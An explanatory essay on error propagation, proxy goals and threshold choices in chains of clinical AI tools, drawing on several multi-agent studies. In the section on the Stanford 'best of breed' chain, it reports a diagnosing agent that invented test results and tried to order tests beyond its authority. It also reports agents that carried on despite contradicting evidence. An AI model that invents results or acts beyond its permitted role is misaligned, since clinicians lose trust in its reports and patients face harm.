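They run each question through the system twice, once unchanged and once with a planted error. For each agent, a separate language model compares the two runs and scores how much the agent's input and output each changed. It gives four scores from 0 to 1, for factual error, hallucination, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance.

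From these pairs REPA estimates two sets of weights for each agent. The weights *A* describe how the planted error and the changes in earlier agents' outputs combine to change this agent's input. The weights *M* describe how much of that change survives in its output:

change in input = A × (planted error and changes in earlier outputs)

change in output = M × change in input

Both *A* and *M* are matrices because a hallucination in one agent's answer may appear as a factual error in the next. REPA predicts the change in the final answer by multiplying the weights along each route from the planted error to the last agent, then adding the products. If agents exchange several rounds of feedback, each round counts as a new agent.

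A made-up example with one score instead of four shows the arithmetic. Agent 1 passes on 0.8 of a planted error. Agent 2 passes on 0.5 of what it receives from agent 1, and agent 3 passes on 0.9 of what it receives from agent 2. Agent 3 also reads agent 1's answer directly and passes on 0.3 of any error there. The predicted effect on the final answer is

0.8 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six arrangements of agents, including a simple sequence, a debate and a hierarchy, with three models from the Qwen family. They checked whether REPA correctly ranked the test conditions by how strongly the system responded to an error. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering, was between 0.83 and 0.85. The best alternative, which predicted the final change directly from the planted error, ignoring the agents in between, scored between 0.36 and 0.58.

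REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 or 0.26 for that alternative. So it might help a hospital judge which of two designs is more worrying, but not estimate how many patients either would harm. Its scores measure how much answers change, and a large change in wording need not make a decision wrong.

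REPA's mathematics also limits what it can represent. Its weights are all zero or positive, so an agent can shrink an error, but errors that arrive by two routes cannot cancel. And REPA predicts no change unless someone plants an error, so it leaves out the mistakes that agents introduce themselves. In the notation above, it estimates something about repair but does not estimate *f*.

In the same experiments, a factual error in material that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The note in Mrs Pardo's chain is closer to the shared case, since the diagnostic model, the coding tool and the clinician all read some version of it. An error in the note, such as the false denial of black stools in the interpreter study, reaches several components that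 might otherwise have checked one another.

### From the origin of an error to its symptom

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems on question answering and programming. For each run, they looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure, then for every point where an agent reused the resulting false belief or bad plan.

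A median of five of these hops separated the origin of a failure from its visible symptom. In the main collection of runs, half of the origins lay within the first 18% of the run. Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to show as a failure, compared with 5 for fabrications. A reviewer who checks only the component that produced the bad output will therefore often miss where the error began.

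The agents had enough information to avoid most of the failures. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those 68 the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. Mrs Pardo's low haemoglobin could similarly contradict a note that she denied black stools, if both were in the same record. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

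Wang and colleagues chose only runs that had failed, so their study leaves out errors that agents caught and repaired, and it can't show how often errors spread. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, and the researchers report no comparison of its full annotations with a human's. In 59% of the runs where human labellers had marked a "decisive" step, the step Claude identified as the error's origin was within one step of it. Claude often chose an earlier step than the labellers did, as one would expect from an annotator looking for the origin, but some of those choices may be wrong.

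### One omitted medicine

In one documented case, an error in a clinical system grew because another component noticed it. The system uses six agents to draft medication care plans for pharmacists, and its developers logged its failures on synthetic patients in early 2026. One test patient was an 86-year-old with advanced kidney disease and a urinary infection, who took ten medicines, including warfarin and digoxin. Small dosing errors with either drug can be dangerous.

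The agent that does the clinical reasoning left one of the ten medicines out of its plan, which triggered a revision that passed through four downstream agents. The run took 41.2 minutes instead of the usual 11 to 13. The log records this delay but no injury. The developers responded by having ordinary code compile the medicine list from the patient's record before the reasoning agent started. After that, the agent covered all the medicines on its first attempt.

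Other revisions in the same log did more damage than the errors they were meant to fix. In March, a software fault added technical messages to the list of clinical objections to a plan. The resulting revision request contained nothing for the reasoning agent to correct, and the agent's refusal overwrote a 91,479-character care plan that had already passed review. In another case, the agent replied with comments on the revision request, and later agents in the chain processed those comments as the plan. For one test patient, a revision to regulatory wording also brought back five misquotations of a kind that an automatic check had already corrected.

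A repair step can therefore spoil a correct case. A chain that sends every objection back for revision, including trivial or false ones, runs this risk more often. The log comes from four synthetic test cases run many times, so it shows how such failures happen but not how often they would occur in a hospital.

### Five administrative tools and a loop

Revisions send work backwards within one case. Feedback can also link administrative tools that are not usually seen as making clinical decisions. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (posted April 2026) simulates scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referral management in primary care. The simulation ran 100 times, using 1,000 synthetic patients generated by a program called Synthea.

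Its main measure, the Cascade Amplification Factor, compares the error of the linked tools with the sum of their separate contributions. A factor of 1 means the errors add up, a lower value means they partly cancel, and a higher value means the chain enlarges them.

| Simulated arrangement | Amplification factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.503 | 0.458 to 0.540 |
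| All five tools, no feedback | 1.009 | 0.925 to 1.099 |
| All five tools, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032 to 2.486 |

The factor of 0.503 should not reassure anyone about individual patients, because a false alarm in one patient does not make up for a missed bleed in another. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a total. If one tool overstates the complexity of some visits and another understates that of others, the practice's overall billing may be nearly right while both groups of patients have wrong records.

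The jump to 2.245 is the striking result, and simple algebra shows how much of it depends on the assumed loop. Suppose that a share *g* of the chain's error returns as new input in each cycle. One unit of error then becomes

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

provided that *g* is below 1. To get from 1.009 to 2.245, *g* has to be about 0.55. A value of 0.16 would already take the factor past 1.2, the level that the study had fixed in advance as clinically relevant, and a value of 0.8 would give a factor of about 5. The simulated loop may be more complicated than this, but the same dependence applies: a modeller who adds a reinforcing loop will find amplification, and the strength chosen for the loop largely determines how much.

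Real measurements of how strongly referrals affect scheduling would therefore be the most valuable input. The study's abstract lists three parameters based on published evidence: a 2% rise in billed work, a shift of 8 percentage points towards higher-paid visit codes, and a 28% error rate in triage. None of them describes this effect. The narrow intervals reflect only random variation between runs of one simulation, and would be just as narrow if the loop did not exist in any clinic. Real patients can also break a loop by ringing the practice to ask about their referral, which the synthetic patients don't do.

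The simulation is more persuasive about the limits of testing. The same five tools gave a factor near 1 without the loop and above 2 with it, so a practice could test every tool, and even the whole sequence end to end, and still miss the loop's effect. In the simulation, about 61% of the harm in the full pipeline was to patients' care rather than to money or paperwork, mostly because patients went without interventions, though that share also depends on how the simulation defines and weights harm.

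Some testimony suggests that reinforcing loops occur in practice. In the United States, insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they agree to pay for it. Medical Economics (2026) quotes Caroline Pearson, executive director of the health technology institute PHTI, as saying that when providers automate their requests and insurers automate the assessment of them, the result can be more rounds of denial and appeal. She says participants in a workshop spoke of "bot wars". Each side's software may be working as its buyer wanted. These are participants' impressions, and they describe growth in the volume of messages, not in clinical error, but a patient may wait for treatment while the exchange goes on.

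### Models that change one another's data

A slower feedback loop runs through the medical record. A model's warning changes a patient's treatment, the treatment changes her outcome, and the record of that outcome becomes training data for the next model.

Suppose that 100 patients share a pattern of test results and that 40 of them would die with usual care. A model flags the pattern, doctors treat these patients early, and only 20 die. A new model trained on those records estimates the risk at 20%, which is correct only while the old model is in use. If the new model replaces it and the ward acts only on risks above 30%, the new score will not prompt early treatment, and 40 of the next 100 patients with this pattern may die.

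*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid et al., 2023) simulated this process using the records of about 130,000 real intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The study simulated the effect of acting on the models' predictions, varying how often clinicians followed them and how well the interventions worked. It held sensitivity at 90% and measured the change in specificity, so a loss of specificity means more false alarms for the same number of correct warnings.

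When Vaid and colleagues retrained a model that predicts death after one period of use, it lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. The loss was 8% to 15% when they built the model after another model, which predicts kidney injury, was already in use. The second result matters most for a chain because the mortality model's developers could do everything properly and still inherit a distortion from another company's product. When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. No updating method kept the models accurate in every scenario, and Vaid and colleagues concluded that hospitals may need to record when a model has influenced care.

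A model's measured accuracy can fall because its warnings led to successful treatment. If a model correctly warns that a patient will die without treatment, and treatment saves her, the warning counts as a false alarm in the record. This becomes dangerous when someone who doesn't know about the warning uses that record to retrain or retire the model. The width of the ranges shows how much depends on clinicians' behaviour, which a hospital rarely knows in advance.

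*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) later proved that the opposite error is possible. When doctors base treatment on predicted outcomes, a harmful model can continue to look accurate. If a model predicts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped them, those patients do badly and the prediction appears correct. The paper also shows that if a model's predicted risks match the observed frequencies both before and after deployment, the model has not changed outcomes, and so has been useless for deciding on treatment. Hospitals often look for stable accuracy when they monitor a model, but it is weak evidence that the model is helping patients.

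Ambient scribes could start a similar loop without predicting anything. They may record mild symptoms that doctors would leave out, which is one possible reading of the psychiatric study of primary care notes. If so, a diagnostic model trained on their notes will learn that the same words indicate less risk than they used to. It may then underestimate the risk to a patient whose doctor still types notes by hand and mentions a symptom only when it is serious. To detect this, a hospital would have to record how each note was written, as well as which predictions the clinician saw.

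## Why can the best components make a worse system?

A hospital that buys its tools separately will probably look for the highest-scoring product for each job, such as ordering tests, reading the results or making the diagnosis. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) built a chain of tools chosen this way. It diagnosed patients less accurately than nearly all the chains they compared it with.

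### A chain of top scorers

The Stanford researchers used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). The researchers split the diagnosis among three agents. A gathering agent asked for examination findings, laboratory tests and scans; an interpreting agent labelled each laboratory value high, normal or low; and a diagnosing agent ranked the possible causes.

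The researchers set aside 20 cases for writing the prompts and split the rest in half. On the first 1,190 cases, each of eight language models did all three tasks alone. GPT-4o had the best score for gathering, GPT-4.1 for interpreting (it labelled 85.4% of values correctly) and Gemini 2.0 Flash for diagnosing (it diagnosed 78.0% of patients correctly). These three models became the "best of breed" chain. On the other 1,190 cases, the researchers compared this chain with 25 other chains and with the eight models working alone.

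The best-of-breed chain put the right diagnosis first in 67.7% of cases. The most accurate chain, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash handled gathering and interpretation and GPT-4o made the diagnosis, reached 77.4%. That score is slightly inflated because the chain was picked as the best of 26 on the test cases. But the best-of-breed chain beat only two of the other 25, whose median was 73.2%. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone reached 75.6%, so giving two of its tasks to models that had outscored it on those tasks lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points.

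Bedi and colleagues traced the failure through the chain. In 7.1% of cases, GPT-4o stopped before it had gathered essential information, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. The rate in the most accurate chain was 1.9%. The diagnosing agent had no authority to order tests but tried to in 13.9% of cases. It also made up test results in 13.9% of cases (165 patients), compared with 0.4% (five patients) in the most accurate chain. The equivalent for Mrs Pardo would be a diagnostic model that needed her haemoglobin result, could not get it, and made up a normal value.

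Nobody had collected the missing results. They were not lost along the way, as details can be when a scribe shortens a consultation, because every agent received the full conversation so far. But missing results may not explain every invention. The researchers classed only 84 cases as short of essential information, so at least 81 of the 165 patients with invented results were not among them. Perhaps Gemini uses more information than the researchers considered essential. When it worked alone, it could order any test.

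### Incompatible models or the wrong scores?

Bedi and colleagues mainly blame incompatibility between the models. They argue that models from different families format and process information differently, so information may get lost or misread when one model passes it to another. As evidence, they report a median accuracy of 71.2% for chains of three different models, compared with 74.3% for chains that used one model throughout and 74.8% for chains in which two of the three agents shared a model.

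This is weak support. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073 and 0.039; corrected threshold 0.0167). Four of the six three-model chains used GPT-4o to gather information, so the comparison partly measures how well GPT-4o gathered it.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers chose the gathering agent by a poor score. The score was the share of guideline-recommended categories of tests and examinations that an agent covered, divided by the number of tests it ordered, so an agent can raise it by ordering less. Across all 34 systems, the score barely correlated with diagnostic accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.057). The researchers also required coverage above 0.5. GPT-4o met this requirement during selection with 0.64, but its coverage fell to 0.46 in the finished chain, below the minimum.

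The results for individual chains help to separate the two explanations.

| Gathers | Interprets | Diagnoses | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.46 | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.71 | 75.9% |
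| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 0.71 | 77.4% |

The first three chains differ only in the gathering agent, and each consists of three different models. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama or Claude recovers more than five of the nearly ten points that separate best of breed from the most accurate chain. Using GPT-4o for every role, which removes any incompatibility between models, recovers only about three. None of the seven chains in which GPT-4o gathered reached 72% accuracy. Higher coverage didn't always lead to better diagnoses, though, since Llama covered more than Gemini but led to worse ones.

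The diagnosis score was also flawed because, during selection, each model diagnosed patients from tests it had chosen itself. Gemini's 78.0% therefore measured its gathering as well as its diagnosing. When paired with the same gathering agent, GPT-4o diagnosed more accurately than Gemini in every comparison the results allow, by roughly one to four points. Best of breed may therefore have contained neither the best gatherer nor the best diagnostician. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that their process scores missed what mattered for diagnosis, but they emphasize compatibility more than these comparisons justify.

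Part of the failure seems to come from combining the models. Gemini's tendency to invent results did much less harm when it chose its own tests than when the chain left it short of information. Testing the diagnosing agent on complete cases would have missed this. A hospital could check for the problem by withholding results and seeing whether the model reports that they are missing or invents them.

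The study covers one hospital, four conditions and models that are now old. No one seems to have published a direct rerun with current models. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites the result, but it is an interview study of people who build, install and use medical agents.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a multi-agent system that their company, TietAI, built and tested on 525 clinicians' questions. When they replaced its reasoning model with a newer one, the score fell from 0.610 to 0.594, a difference small enough to be chance. The test software was passing on only the last message of each conversation. When it passed on the whole conversation, the system with the newer model scored 0.660. Fixing this handoff helped more than the upgrade had, but their version history lists no run of the older model with whole conversations,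 so it is unclear whether the newer model was an improvement. The full system also scored about the same as its first agent working alone (0.677 against 0.674).

### The best rule for one part depends on the others

Engineers and economists studied this problem long before language models existed. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* defines a *team decision problem* as one in which each agent receives its own measurement and chooses an action, and the team's loss depends on all the actions and on the true state of the world. The task is to find the set of rules for choosing actions that gives the lowest expected loss. The economist Roy Radner showed in the 1960s that linear rules can be optimal when the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions and the loss is quadratic. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

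Tenney and Sandell (1981), in *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, applied this approach to sensors that share the job of detecting something. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, gives the best rule for one sensor when the rules of all the others are fixed. Having made an observation *y*, it should send the message *d* that minimises

Σ P(H | y) × a(H, d)

The sum runs over the possible truths H, such as "ill" and "healthy". P(H | y) is the probability of each truth given the observation, and a(H, d) is the average final loss if H is true and the sensor sends *d*. That loss depends on what the other components do with the message, so changing their rules can change the sensor's best rule. The result assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is known, one component's observation provides no further information about another's.

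Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that a missed illness counts as 10 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. Choosing this ratio already involves a judgement about patients' interests. A triage tool has a strict setting, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.90, and a lenient one, with sensitivity 0.98 and specificity 0.60. The clinic can act on the triage result directly, or it can give every flagged patient a second, conditionally independent test, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, and act only if both results are positive.

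| Arrangement | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict triage alone | 20 | 90 | 290 |
| Lenient triage alone | 2 | 360 | 380 |
| Strict triage, then second test | 28 | 4.5 | 284.5 |
| Lenient triage, then second test | 11.8 | 18 | 136 |

The strict triage setting is better alone, but the lenient one is much better when the second test follows it, because that test removes 342 of the lenient setting's 360 false alarms. No later test can detect illness in a patient whom triage never sends on. The lenient setting sends 458 patients for the second test instead of 170. It saves 148.5 units of cost for these 288 extra tests, so it is worse if each test costs more than about 0.52 units.

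Tsitsiklis's formula leads to the same conclusion for a single patient. If the clinic acts directly on triage, the penalty is 10 for clearing an ill patient and 1 for flagging a healthy one, so the tool should flag anyone whose chance of illness exceeds 1 in 11. If a second test follows and adds no penalty of its own, the average penalty for flagging a healthy patient falls to 0.05. The second test misses one ill patient in ten, so flagging an ill patient carries an average penalty of 1, still 9 less than clearing her. The tool should therefore flag anyone whose chance of illness exceeds about 1 in 180.

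A buyer who compared the two settings in isolation would reject the one that makes the better chain. Tsitsiklis notes more generally that the best messages for a team can be very poor when read as individual decisions. In the Stanford chain, likewise, an agent that orders few tests may work well with a diagnostician who can ask for more, but be dangerous with one who cannot.

Measuring the whole chain does not solve the problem if people change only one part at a time. Suppose each second test costs 0.2, and a clinic starts with strict triage and no second test, at a total cost of 290. Adding the test raises the total to 318.5, and switching to lenient triage raises it to 380, but making both changes lowers it to 227.6. Two departments that each tried one change and measured the total cost would both undo it. This is one reason to design or train the parts together.

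Even two copies of the same model may need different settings. In an example that Tsitsiklis takes from Tenney and Sandell, the penalty is 1 for one wrong sensor but more than 2 when two sensors are wrong together. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are ill, and that a model can be set to judge either 98% of ill and 60% of healthy patients correctly, or 60% of ill and 98% of healthy patients. It makes 210 mistakes on either setting. If the errors of two copies are independent given the patient's true condition, both copies are wrong about roughly 80 patients when they share a setting, but only 8 when they have opposite settings. A hospital that chose the best setting for one model and used it for both copies would therefore get the worse pair.

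How the components are connected also matters. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, reviewed chains in which each detector passes its conclusion to the next. With two detectors, the best chain does at least as well as the best arrangement in which both report separately to a centre that makes the decision. With many detectors, the chance of a miss falls much more slowly in a chain than when all report separately. A chain also performs badly if a link in the middle breaks. These results favour letting clinicians see what several tools found, instead of only the output of the last one.

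These theorems assume that the designer knows how often each component errs and that this rate stays fixed. A language model's error rate can change with its prompt, inputs and updates, as GPT-4o's falling coverage illustrates. But a language model can also write that a symptom is uncertain or that a test is missing, whereas the theory mostly concerns sensors that can send only a few distinct messages. Neither difference changes the main conclusion that a component's score in isolation leaves out what the other components will do with its output.

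### When dividing the work helps

Some experiments have found large benefits from dividing work among agents. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave language models batches of 5 to 80 small jobs. The jobs were finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. The study compared a single agent that received the whole batch with an orchestrator that sent each job to a separate worker with one tool.

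| Arrangement | Accuracy with 5 jobs | Accuracy with 80 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for the whole batch | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Orchestrator and separate workers | 90.6% | 65.3% |

The best of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini, kept 91.4% accuracy on 80 jobs when separate workers divided them, compared with 33.9% when one agent did everything. At that load, dividing the work also cut the text the model processed by a factor of about 65. Some of the single agent's drop in accuracy came from formatting failures, because many large batches on the two weakest models ended early without returning a valid file.

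Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* describes an experiment too narrow to support the senior researcher's claim, quoted there, that the future of healthcare AI lies in coordinated teams of focused agents. The jobs were unrelated, so no worker agent depended on another's answer, and Klang and colleagues state that they did not evaluate clinical decision-making. They showed that a model does better with one job at a time than with 80 in one prompt. The multi-agent system also lost accuracy as batches grew, although each worker still had only one job. That loss most likely came from the orchestrator, which had to read the whole list and merge all the replies.

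Teams that discuss one case are closer to clinical practice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested models on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists, and on 1,000 altered versions of those cases. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. The score, from 0 to 100%, penalises harmful recommendations and omissions in proportion to their severity. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

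In a 2026 update, the researchers tested several kinds of team: a model reviewing its own answer, a second model revising the first one's answer, and a final model combining several independent answers. Teams did not always beat a single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when they reviewed a different model's work than when they reviewed their own. Wu and colleagues suggest that models from different companies make partly different errors, which a reviewer can catch. They also warn that assembling models without regard to their order or relative strength can worsen performance.

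Mixed teams did well in diagnosis too, which counts against the idea that models from different companies are inherently incompatible. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of three "doctor" agents that discussed each case under a supervising model. On a set of rare diseases, a team with one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ranked the right diagnosis first in 39.3% of cases. The best team of three identical models did so in 36.6%, and the best single model in 37.6%. On 165 complex case reports, the mixed team scored 36.4% and the best uniform team 35.8%, a difference of one patient.

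The mixed team's advantage was clearer in the top ten diagnoses, which included the right one in 61.4% of the rare-disease cases, against 57.1% for the best uniform team. Discussion among identical models sometimes made results worse. Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro included the right diagnosis in 51.9% of cases, compared with 56.4% for a single copy. Yuan and colleagues think that identical models reinforce one another's mistakes.

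In both the NOHARM and the mixed-vendor experiments, every model received the full case, so if one overlooked a detail, another could still find it. In the Stanford chain, if the gathering agent did not order a test, no later agent had the result. These findings are compatible if performance depends on whether later agents can make up for what an earlier one left out. The same models might help one another when they share a case but fail when each depends on what the previous one collected.

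Existing studies can't settle this question because, as *AI Consilium* (2026) observes, researchers typically make several changes at once when they replace one model with a team. A better score therefore doesn't show that the interaction between models caused the improvement. Prompts, for instance, can matter as much as the division of work. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, dividing the task led to reliable improvements in detecting warning signs only when the agents also had prompts based on clinical guidelines. The gains were largest for small and medium-sized models, so they may shrink as models improve.

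Teams also need more computation. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites one benchmark in which clinical agents processed 10 to 100 times as much text for accuracy gains of 0.5% to 8.9%, none of which were statistically significant. According to the review, agents are most defensible when the evidence comes from sources that can't all be fed to one validated model, when the next step depends on an intermediate result, and when a person can inspect the evidence behind the output. Mrs Pardo's case meets the first two conditions, because her speech, blood results and medication list go to different tools, and the result of one test may determine whether she needs another. Whether it meets the third depends on how much of that evidence her clinician can see.

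A better experiment would keep the models, prompts and computing budget the same and separately vary whether the agents come from one company or several, whether each agent sees the whole case, and whether the diagnosing agent may order further tests. If incompatibility caused the Stanford failure, mixed chains should do worse than uniform ones even with an equally good gathering agent, and letting the diagnosing agent order tests should make little difference. If missing information caused it, letting that agent order tests should close most of the gap, whichever companies made the models.

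## Whose priorities does each component serve?

Suppose Mrs Pardo's clinic fixes every problem described so far, so that the scribe omits nothing, mistakes are rare, and the components suit one another. The chain can still fail her, even if every statement in it is true, because each component serves a goal that its developer or buyer chose, and that goal may not be hers. A component may be optimised for a proxy that differs from what she needs. A threshold may settle a trade-off between harms that nobody discussed with her. Her wishes may also never reach a component that could act on them.

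### An accurate proxy for the wrong thing

The classic example is a commercial tool that helped US health systems choose patients for extra support with complex illnesses, examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019). The tool predicted each patient's future healthcare costs, which health systems treated as a measure of need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care, so they received lower scores. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of selected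 patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The measured bias fell by 84% when the researchers and the manufacturer trained a version of the tool to predict a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone. Better cost prediction would not have helped, because the tool already predicted costs well.

Mrs Pardo could lose out in the same way. Suppose her clinic uses predicted cost to decide which patients a community nurse visits. She has put off appointments for years because nobody else can sit with her husband, so her past costs are low. The tool correctly predicts that she will cost little, and ranks her below a healthier patient who sees doctors more often.

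A coding tool's proxy is even further removed from the patient. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, relays one developer's report that its software assigned codes with more than 95% accuracy at a five-hospital system and cut the emergency departments' coding costs by over $1 million a year. Neither figure measures patients' health. That is harmless if the tool only reads finished notes, but less so if a hospital starts shaping its notes to suit the codes. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, point out that scribes inherit the templates and billing logic of the record systems they work in. The diagnostic model then reads a note written partly for billing.

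### Do scribes raise bills?

US doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, up to level 5 for the most complex. *Coding intensity* is roughly the average level billed. Advisory Board (2026) describes three ways a scribe could raise a doctor's income. Fuller notes may justify level 4 or 5, the scribe may suggest codes the doctor would have left out, and the time saved may let the doctor see more patients. Only the first two raise the bill for a given visit.

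Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, using nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. UCSF reports that adopters generated 5.8% more relative value units, the units in which US insurers measure doctors' work, and that insurers did not refuse more of their claims. According to Advisory Board, the gain was worth roughly $3,000 a year per physician. But relative value units rise with both the number of visits and the level at which each is billed, so the increase does not show how much coding intensity changed. Adopters may also differ from non-adopters, and a steady refusal rate does not show that the codes were right.

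The analytics company Trilliant Health studied coding levels directly at six large health systems that had publicly adopted scribes, using national claims data from 2018 to 2024 (described in HLTH, 2026). Visits shifted towards higher levels in all six. But the United States changed the rules for choosing the level of an office visit in January 2021, and billing also shifted upwards in many places where no scribe was in use. The rise in the six systems is therefore evidence about scribes only to the extent that it exceeds the rise elsewhere.

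Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, does not treat the result as proof of abuse. Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* suggests that the higher coding levels may reflect more accurate notes rather than deliberate overbilling. HLTH argues that doctors probably undercoded before and that AI is correcting this. For example, a tired doctor who dealt with three problems may have typed up only one and billed accordingly.

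Both sides of the dispute have money at stake. Blue Health Intelligence, a data company tied to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, attributed about $2.3 billion of extra spending to more aggressive coding enabled by AI, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls such claims unsubstantiated and mentions other causes, including an ageing population. Caroline Pearson, the health technology institute director who described the "bot wars" over prior authorisation, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes were raising coding intensity. Her account is hearsay, but some of the people she cited had reason to deny the claim. HLTH notes that one vendor advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician, over four times the San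 Francisco figure.

Scribes probably raise billing levels somewhat, but it is unclear how much of the rise corrects earlier undercoding and how much is inflation. A fairly simple study could separate the two. Independent coders would listen to recordings of visits with and without a scribe, assign a level to each, and compare it with the level billed. If doctors used to undercode, the billed levels would be below the coders' levels for unscribed visits and match them for scribed visits. If scribes inflate codes, the billed levels for scribed visits would be above the coders' levels.

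Even a correct increase in coding level may not benefit the patient. Oakes told TechTarget that when coding intensity rises, patients see higher bills but do not necessarily receive more or better care. Mrs Pardo's visit could properly be coded at a high level because her doctor must decide about an anticoagulant and a possible admission. Those two decisions already justify the code, so her husband's situation hardly affects it. The coding tool would get a perfect score whether or not anyone arranged care for him.

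Insurers are responding with automated rules of their own. According to a policy brief cited in HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, an article on a small trade site, Cigna has automatically cut many level 4 and 5 claims by one level since October 2025, unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. If that is right, hospitals have a new reason to make notes longer, which does not help the clinicians who must find the important line in them.

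### The trade-off inside a threshold

When a model estimates a probability, somebody must still choose the threshold at which the tool advises action. That choice implies how bad a false negative is compared with a false positive, as the two triage settings in the previous section illustrated. Developers often leave the choice to a statistical rule. A common one is *Youden's index*, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This rule also weighs one error against the other, although it looks neutral, and the weighting can be derived with some algebra.

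Let π be the share of patients who are ill, *m* the harm of missing one of them, and *a* the harm of a false alarm. The average harm per patient is

π × m × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × a × (1 − specificity)

Youden's index gives the two error rates equal weight. It therefore minimises harm only if π × m = (1 − π) × a, which means that

m / a = (1 − π) / π

The rule counts one missed illness as equal to 9 false alarms if 10% of patients are ill, and to 99 if 1% are ill. A developer who maximises plain accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Clinicians and patients might reject all three ratios if they saw them, but a product's specification may list only the resulting sensitivity and specificity.

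The right ratio also differs between patients. Suppose Mrs Pardo's blood count is slightly low but steady, and the recommendation tool estimates a 5% chance that she will have a serious bleed in the next two days. The clinic can admit her, or send her home with a blood test booked for the next morning and clear instructions on when to call an ambulance. If a serious bleed does 100 units more harm at home than in hospital, where treatment is close by, going home adds an expected 0.05 × 100 = 5 units of harm. Admission is better only if being admitted does her less than 5 units of harm.

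| Whose weights | Expected harm of going home | Harm of admission | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's default | 5 | 2 | Admission |
| Mrs Pardo's, with her husband alone | 5 | 10 | Home |
| Mrs Pardo's, with someone to stay with him | 5 | 3 | Admission |

The tool's 2 units cover the ordinary burdens of a hospital stay, such as infections and poor sleep. Mrs Pardo's 10 include the danger to a man who can't manage alone. With these values, the tool advises admission when the chance of a bleed exceeds 2%, while she would accept it only above 10%. She doesn't dispute any of the medical facts the tool uses, including the 5%.

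The third row matters most in practice because it shows that Mrs Pardo's own weights favour admission once somebody can stay with her husband. A tool that chooses only between "admit" and "discharge" would not reveal this, and a clinician who simply overrode the tool to respect her wish would send her home unnecessarily.

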